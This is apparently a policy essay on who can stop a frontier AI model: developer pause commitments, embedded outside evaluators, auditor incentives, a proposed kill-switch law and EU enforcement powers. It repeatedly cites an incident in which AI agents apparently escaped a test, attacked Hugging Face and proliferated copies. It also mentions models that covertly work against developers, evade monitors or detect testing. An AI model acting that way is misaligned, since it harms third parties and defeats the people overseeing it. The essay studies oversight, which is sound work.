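- Anthropic is clearly ahead. It has, or will soon have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
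- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for its safety. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good.

Neither commitment applies in a close race with even one careless competitor. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the second commitment would apply only 41% of the time.

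Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem, in which no company can achieve alone what all of them could achieve together. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

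Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement that the danger levels were harder to judge than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and newer models were available by the time they finished. Later levels might require some safeguards that no company could provide alone, and governments had been slow to act. Anthropic considered defining the later levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

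Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member described the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase comes from the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and ordered them to ignore him if he asked for release. Anthropic could always lift its own restrictions by revising the policy.

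Anthropic has revised the policy often. It lists eight versions up to May 2026, and a ninth took effect in July. Changes need the approval of the company's board, which consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Kydland and Prescott's proposal would instead make a change wait two years before taking effect. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) still has an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors.

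Before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it had already dropped another. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before its models reached the third, but then released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards without doing everything the promise required. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

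Critics think these changes damage trust in other AI companies as well as in Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider safety promises from any AI company worthless. He asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot. One of the new policy's two remaining commitments to delay requires strong evidence of how competitors behave, which is harder to obtain if nobody trusts developers' promises.

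Time inconsistency explains part of what happened. Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, so it got some of the benefits early, and it dropped the burdensome part before a model had triggered it. But the argument about careless competitors would matter even to someone with no money at stake. A regulator with power over Anthropic alone would face the same problem, because stopping one company might simply let another take the lead. To avoid this, whoever holds the backstop would need power over all the leading developers. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern every relevant developer.

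### A delay nobody had promised

Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic slowed down anyway. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks so it could improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He says no incident prompted the decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused general release of new advanced models.

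A six-week delay is a real sacrifice in an industry where, by Amodei's account, the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so it counts against the view that a developer will never stop when stopping hurts it. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. It still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because before its stock market listing the company had told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in an investor disclosure carries legal risk. The threat of an outside penalty made Anthropic's account easier to believe.

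The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so puts it at a near-term disadvantage, and sometimes does not. This makes it hard for outsiders to predict when the company will be willing to accept such a disadvantage.

Amodei also makes a broader promise. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that he believes AI can be built safely and quotes him as adding that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Even if he would keep that promise whatever the consequences, it offers no protection if Anthropic's belief is mistaken, because only a change in that belief would trigger the stop. Amodei seems to accept that more is necessary. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he proposes independent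 safety tests, with a government power to block models that fail them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on independent checkers took place in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the experiment hired and paid a private firm, which measured the plant's pollution in three seasons and reported to the state regulator.

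Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
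- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Plants in the old system paid about $480 on average, which was often less than the cost of taking proper measurements.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'.

With a fifth of the readings checked, an auditor who falsified ten of them would have had about an 11% chance of escaping every check.

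The old system had largely failed. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where they would satisfy the regulator without raising suspicion.

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Old system | New system |
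|---|---|---|
| Reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Found by the colleges | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings in the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced these false readings by 80%.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

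Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the readings varied. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. This result is less certain than the one on false reports because it depends partly on a few plants in the old system that had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance.

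The experiment introduced all four parts together, so it cannot show that changing who pays would be enough. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Without the repeat measurements, for instance, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. Reported pollution did jump when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped.

Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Scholl recounts in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could go to a more compliant agency if they disliked the rating. He expects the same problem if AI developers can choose among licensed private auditors, as some have proposed. Assigning auditors at random would help, but he notes that it would also remove the competition that is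 supposed to make them improve their methods.

Several things that made the Gujarat system work are missing in AI. An engineering college could sample the same chimney within weeks and compare the result with a legal limit. Nobody can measure as clearly whether a model is dangerous, as Anthropic found with its biological tests. Honest reports also mattered in Gujarat because the regulator used its powers. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. The plants were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million of capital each, whereas Anthropic's stock market value was around $1.3 trillion soon after its listing.

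The experiment also tested only detection, the first step in a backstop. It shows that independent pay and repeat checks can make a checker more honest, but not that a regulator would be willing to stop a nationally important company or able to do so within hours.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, the holder of a backstop had legal power and its own money but still acted too late. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that Boeing had added repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

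The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft before airlines can use it. For the 737 MAX, it delegated many of the checks to Boeing employees, who acted on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2020 report, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives criticised this conflict of interest. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that Boeing had withheld important information about the aircraft's software from the FAA.

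Congress set the FAA's budget, and the agency could ground the aircraft without Boeing's consent. But much of its information came from people whose jobs depended on Boeing. A regulator in that position may never learn that it should use its powers, even though its funding and authority are independent.

Better information would not have been enough, however. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came three months after that estimate. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China and the European Union had done so. The FAA was formally independent of Boeing, but that had not made it willing to order a costly grounding based on its own estimate.

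### What an outside holder gets wrong

Outsiders usually know less about a system than the people who built it. Hatheway notes that most researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the developers, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. An agency that takes no money from the industry might therefore be unable to hire enough people who understand the evidence. Without them, it would miss some dangers and sometimes order a stop when there was no danger.

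Slowness is a serious problem in an emergency but much less so for decisions that a developer plans in advance. A government can require approval before a new model is trained or released. If the reviewers are slow, the developer has to wait, which costs money but doesn't let the new model cause harm in the meantime. Prior approval doesn't work for an agent that has already escaped control.

Regulators can also come to serve the industry they oversee, which economists call capture. They may rely on its experts, hope to work for it later, or face pressure from politicians who want it to succeed. Hatheway points out that the Trump administration's stated goal was "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in AI. A government that believes it is in a race has some of the same reasons to keep going as a developer does, so moving the backstop from the developer to the government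 would leave a common cause of failure in place.

The holder of a powerful backstop can also become a danger by misusing it. An official who is blamed for every accident but gets no credit for useful products has a reason to use it too often. The official could also use it to punish a company that criticises the government or to help a rival.

A law could reduce this danger by stating the conditions for an order, making the order expire after a few days, and letting a court review it while it is in force. Reviewing the order after it takes effect would not delay the stop in an emergency, but a mistaken order would still harm the developer and its customers until the court acts. That harm may be considerable if hospitals or power companies rely on the model.

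### Which dependence matters for which failure

A backstop doesn't need to be independent in every respect. It needs to be independent of whatever caused the primary safeguard to fail.

| Why the primary safeguard failed | Dependence that matters most | Suitable backstop |
|---|---|---|
| A software fault or sudden escape | Working parts | The developer's own fast shutdown, on systems the agent cannot reach |
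| The developer misjudged the danger | Information | Someone who can collect and judge the evidence separately |
| The developer saw the danger but stopping was expensive | Money and permission | A holder with its own funds and the legal power to stop |
| The developer feared that competitors would carry on | Permission from any of them | A holder with power over all the leading developers |

In the first case, giving control to an outsider would probably make the backstop worse. In the third, a developer's own backstop deserves little trust unless the developer has used it several times at a real sacrifice, and even then the developer's owners or finances may change. Misjudgement is harder to guard against, because an outsider who sees only the developer's summary is likely to repeat the developer's mistake. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a company, are one attempt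 to solve this.

Nobody knows in advance which kind of failure will come, so the developer should be able to stop at once, and an outsider should be able to overrule a decision to continue. The outsider would need to receive serious alerts directly to know when the developer had chosen not to act. It would not always have to act fast, since two weeks passed between OpenAI's June alert and the attack on Hugging Face.

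## Who holds a backstop over frontier AI now, and how independent are they?

At the end of 2026, only employees of the company that built a frontier model can stop it within minutes. Outsiders have gained much better access to developers since the attack on Hugging Face, mainly as embedded evaluators, who can report what they find but can't switch anything off. Some public authorities have or are seeking the power to restrict a model, but they act more slowly and somebody first has to tell them that something is wrong.

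The table shows the main holders and would-be holders as of December 2026.

| Holder | What it can see | Who pays it | Can it stop a model? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Nearly everything | The developer | Yes | Minutes in principle, weeks in OpenAI's case |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | METR's own funders | No, it reports | After each assessment |
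| Accenture at Anthropic | Not yet settled | Anthropic | No, it reports | After each assessment |
| Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | METR takes no money from AI companies; OpenAI supplies Apollo's computing | No, they report | Months |
| OpenAI's nonprofit parent | The company's safety decisions, if it asks | Its stake in OpenAI | Yes | Depends on when it hears of a problem |
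| Signatories of the White House Accord | Their own systems | Themselves | Only their own models | Each company decides |
| US Department of Homeland Security, if the AI Kill Switch Act passes | Whatever reaches the department | Taxpayers | Yes | Untested |
| European Commission | Documents and models that it demands to see | Taxpayers | Yes, on the EU market | Probably weeks or months |

### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

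On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had begun giving a team from METR such access by 15 October.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these redactions in public without revealing what Anthropic withheld.

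These terms resulted from a dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. This conflict is hard to resolve because the same facts about how a company trained a model may be both commercially valuable and essential for judging its risks.

METR's terms are the most generous of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute openly. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A favourable report from that tier is weak evidence, because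 readers can't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

Accenture, a large consulting company, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards through its specialist AI business, Faculty, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, while METR would use its own funding. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

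Anthropic says embedded evaluators can assess how the company operates, check that it keeps its safety commitments, look for blind spots, report incidents and inform the public. These functions all produce information, but none lets the evaluators stop a model. Anthropic adds that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility".

An embedded evaluator can improve detection and make the developer's decisions more visible, but somebody else still has to make those decisions. Since the evaluator cannot stop the harm by itself, it is not a backstop in the strict sense.

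### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behaviour, and will separately assess its monitoring.
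- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI says this access will help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Like Anthropic, it describes a right for assessors to investigate and report, but no power to halt a training run or withdraw a model.

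Apollo Research's terms are the most detailed. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

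The rule is stricter for anything Apollo learns by talking to employees, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

How much the public can learn from a refusal depends on how often OpenAI refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose 10% of the statements that Apollo wants to publish would reveal a serious safety problem. OpenAI declines to attest to 80% of those, and also to 20% of the harmless ones, to protect trade secrets. A refusal should then raise a reader's estimate of the chance of a serious problem from 10% to about 31%. More than two-thirds of refusals would still be innocent, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

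What assessors can learn also depends on which employees they can talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee who believes that managers are ignoring a danger would therefore have good reason to stay silent.

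Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

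Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR proposed in October, although METR will set its own priorities within the training run it examines. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI and the assessors have published most of these terms.

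Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but he finds that the terms fall short of what Altman promised in September. That seems right, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and could not read the company's messages would struggle to learn what was going on.

The terms are still better than those of a pilot that OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system, and they found several new weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the public got a broad summary, and OpenAI could remove sensitive information from it without the evaluators being allowed to disclose the removal. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses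 affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked these fixes.

The summary appeared on 22 October, 72 days after the exercise ended. OpenAI received the findings directly, so it could start repairs much earlier. But outsiders who might have pressed the company to stop would not have known there was a reason to do so until the summary came out.

### Why outsiders need to be inside

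The best argument for embedded evaluators is that external testing without them usually comes too late. Since GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models before release. Until recently, though, outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such late access is not enough.

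Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the company as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every system and how staff respond to an alert. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

The July attack supports the first two points. One of the models involved was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so it would never have had a pre-release test. The most serious human failures were decisions to let tests continue or resume, which examining a finished model could not have revealed. Apollo had an interest in making this argument, since it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator and signed with OpenAI seven weeks later, but the argument fits what happened well.

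The access OpenAI granted in November might not have been enough to catch the same problem. An evaluator who saw the 27 June alert and the staff's messages could have challenged the decision to let the run continue. Under the November terms, no evaluator can read those messages, and METR's alignment assessment covers only one training run. Apollo would have had the best chance of catching the problem, because it will examine internal use and behaviour that the monitors flag, but it might not have read the records until months later.

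Even a well-placed evaluator has to persuade someone to act. If an evaluator noticed 60% of the dangers a developer had misjudged, raised half of those in time, and persuaded the developer to stop in half of the cases it raised in time, it would prevent 15% of the harms.

| Change to the arrangement | Harms prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| The evaluator raises 90% of what it notices in time | 27% |
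| Someone with the power to stop acts on 90% of timely warnings | 27% |
| Both | 49% |

Continuous access to alerts would make the first change, and giving an outside authority the power to act on an evaluator's warning would make the second. Neither company has published an arrangement that does both. An evaluator's presence can still have some effect, because staff may take more care over a decision if they know an outsider will read about it. Nobody has measured that effect in an AI company.

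### Conflicts of interest

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times, they set three minimum conditions: a frontier AI company should not own or govern the evaluator, the two should have no other significant business together, and the evaluator should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

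METR comes closest to meeting these conditions. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, although developers give it computing credits. Accenture has more money at stake, because it sells services that help businesses adopt AI and Anthropic pays for its evaluations. The letter rules out payment by a developer only if it depends on the findings. But if Anthropic can choose whether to renew a contract, an evaluator may still expect a harsh report to reduce its income. The auditors in Gujarat faced similar pressure before the experiment changed how they were paid.

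Goodfire's position is even more awkward, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and will use Goodfire's commercial platform. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the company is closer to a supplier than to an independent check.

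David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not a meaningful check because it isn't independent enough, it has too few people, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

Gyges's argument about independence relies partly on METR's own disclosures. METR has written that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. That standard would be sensible if there were enough qualified evaluators, but the field is so small that applying it strictly could leave the work to people who don't understand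 the evidence.

METR's conduct is also some evidence against the suspicion. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. After seeing unpublished material, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that claim. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have published this. However, the dispute was about an argument, and a finding that would force Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model would be a much harder test of METR's independence.

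Gyges's argument about staffing is stronger. METR's six people could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that Anthropic searched for incidents. They will have to rely on AI models to choose what they read, so people may never see a danger that those models overlook. But evaluators don't need to read everything. They could check a random sample, inspect the monitoring system and ask to see every alert that the company's staff dismissed.

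The hardest objection to answer is that embedded evaluators lack authority. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisor away, and the agency behind the supervisor can issue orders. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. It could publish a damning report, but it would have to consider whether it might lose access as a result. A law that guaranteed access would remove this worry, but it wouldn't give evaluators the power to stop a model.

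### A market in auditors

Scholl describes a proposal to make outside assessment more regular. A government would set safety standards and license private, independent verification organisations to judge whether developers met them. Developers that chose to take part would get some protection from legal liability, and a verification organisation that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence.

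Anthropic and OpenAI now choose their own evaluators. The proposal would improve on this by having a public body decide who is fit to assess a developer. But the developer would still choose among the licensed organisations, as banks chose among credit rating agencies.

Customers may not push auditors to be strict. Someone buying a building wants strict fire inspections because they don't want to lose the building, but the buyer of an AI system may prefer a lenient auditor, since much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. Scholl also doubts that the threat of punishment would keep auditors strict. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, its accountants faced a fine of only $745,000, and governments have avoided closing large accounting firms because so few are left.

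Such an organisation will hesitate to act as a backstop if doing so means losing a large share of its income. In an earlier version of the idea, by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the private regulator could impose meaningful penalties on a developer. The newer version, from the nonprofit Fathom, leaves those out, so an auditor's main threat would be to refuse certification and lose the customer.

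Scholl's criticism applies much more to Accenture than to METR, which doesn't depend on fees. It is a warning about what could happen if embedded evaluation grows into an industry and the companies being evaluated keep paying for it.

### OpenAI's nonprofit parent

OpenAI has one backstop holder above its management with the power to stop a model, its nonprofit parent. When the company restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that left safety and security decisions under the nonprofit's control. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this the narrow domain in which total nonprofit control survived. It argues that the nonprofit must answer for the decisions behind the July attack, including how to supervise an untested model and how soon to resume testing, because they fell within that domain.

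The nonprofit could act without the managers' permission as soon as it learned of a danger. But it relies on the company for information, and it owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a long pause would reduce the value of its own assets. In June and early July, even the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand what the agents were doing, and the nonprofit could hardly have overruled decisions whose importance nobody had explained to it.

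The attorneys general can also sue. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit can change how a company behaves for years, but it is far too slow to stop a particular incident, since this one began about four months after the attack.

### The White House Accord

The US government's main response so far has been voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026).

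The Accord has had some effect. Anthropic referred to it when announcing METR's access, and OpenAI said its November agreements supported its Accord commitments. The Accord may also have made a weaker arrangement look sufficient. Mowshowitz notes that in November OpenAI mentioned the Accord but not Altman's earlier, much more demanding promise of employee-like access.

The Accord adds very little as a backstop. It leaves each company in control of its own models, and a company that broke the agreement would face embarrassment instead of an order to stop. It could help with the collective action problem described earlier, because several competitors accepted the same terms at once. But agreeing to have auditors doesn't commit any of them to pause.

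### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill before the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would go much further. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI said publicly that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

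These parts match the two conditions for a credible backstop. The first ensures that a shutdown can work, and the second gives the decision to someone who won't lose sales by ordering one. The power to order a slowdown also helps, because officials may be more willing to limit a model for a few days than to switch off something that hospitals and businesses rely on.

The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. The bill covers incidents outside structured testing, but the attack came from a structured test. It also covers systems that a developer offers to others. Of the two models involved, only GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, and OpenAI was running it internally at the time.

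Developers have to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests to find it, and without an exemption of this kind they might test less, because each bad result could bring a shutdown order. But the exemption should end when the test is no longer contained, because an agent that has reached another company's servers does the same damage whether it began in a test or in a product.

Even if the bill had applied, a shutdown order responding to the breach would have come too late. OpenAI did not discover the breach until a week after it began, and the government could not have ordered the company to stop something that nobody had connected to it. An order in late June could have prevented the attack, but only if OpenAI had reported an alert that its own staff considered tolerable. The power to order a shutdown would therefore need to come with a duty to report early warnings, or with an evaluator who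 could send them directly to the department.

The requirement to maintain a working shutdown might have helped more. OpenAI took nine days to find and stop every copy of the research model's family. If the law had required the company to prove in advance that it could stop them all, a drill might have revealed the gaps. The requirement would be useful even if no official ever ordered a shutdown.

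Homeland Security would not depend on developers for funding or permission to act. It would still be subject to politics, and the administration that wants American companies to lead in AI would decide whether to stop one of them. Consulting two other senior officials makes a rash order less likely, but it takes time and gives more people the chance to object.

None of this binds anyone unless Congress passes the bill. If it hasn't become law when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The same is true of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), another House bill. State law won't provide a backstop soon. Illinois, for example, will have audits from 2028, but an audit informs the state and doesn't stop a model that is already causing harm.

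### Powers already in force

The European Commission has the strongest legal power of any outside holder described here. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

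The Commission doesn't depend on developers for money or permission, and it relies on them less for information because it has the right to examine their models. It also has less reason than the US government to protect American companies, although those companies may suspect it of favouring European competitors.

The Commission's power has two weaknesses as a backstop. Gathering evidence and giving the developer a chance to respond takes time, so the Commission is better suited to dealing with a model that has a lasting fault than with an agent loose on a network. Its power to restrict a model also applies to the European market, so withdrawing a product there would not necessarily stop the developer from running the same model in its own laboratory in California, where the July attack began.

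The fine might not always be enough either. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million. A developer could find that cheaper than withdrawing its best model from the European market for a year, though it would also have to weigh the damage to its reputation and its relations with governments.

Outside power over a model has been tested once, in the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Critics complained that the suspension had no clear criteria. Without them, a developer can't know which behaviour will lead to a suspension or which repairs will end it, customers can't prepare for an interruption, and the public can't tell a safety decision from a political one. A backstop holder that acts without published criteria may also find it harder to act again, because the developer and its customers will have reason to challenge the decision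 before they look at the danger.
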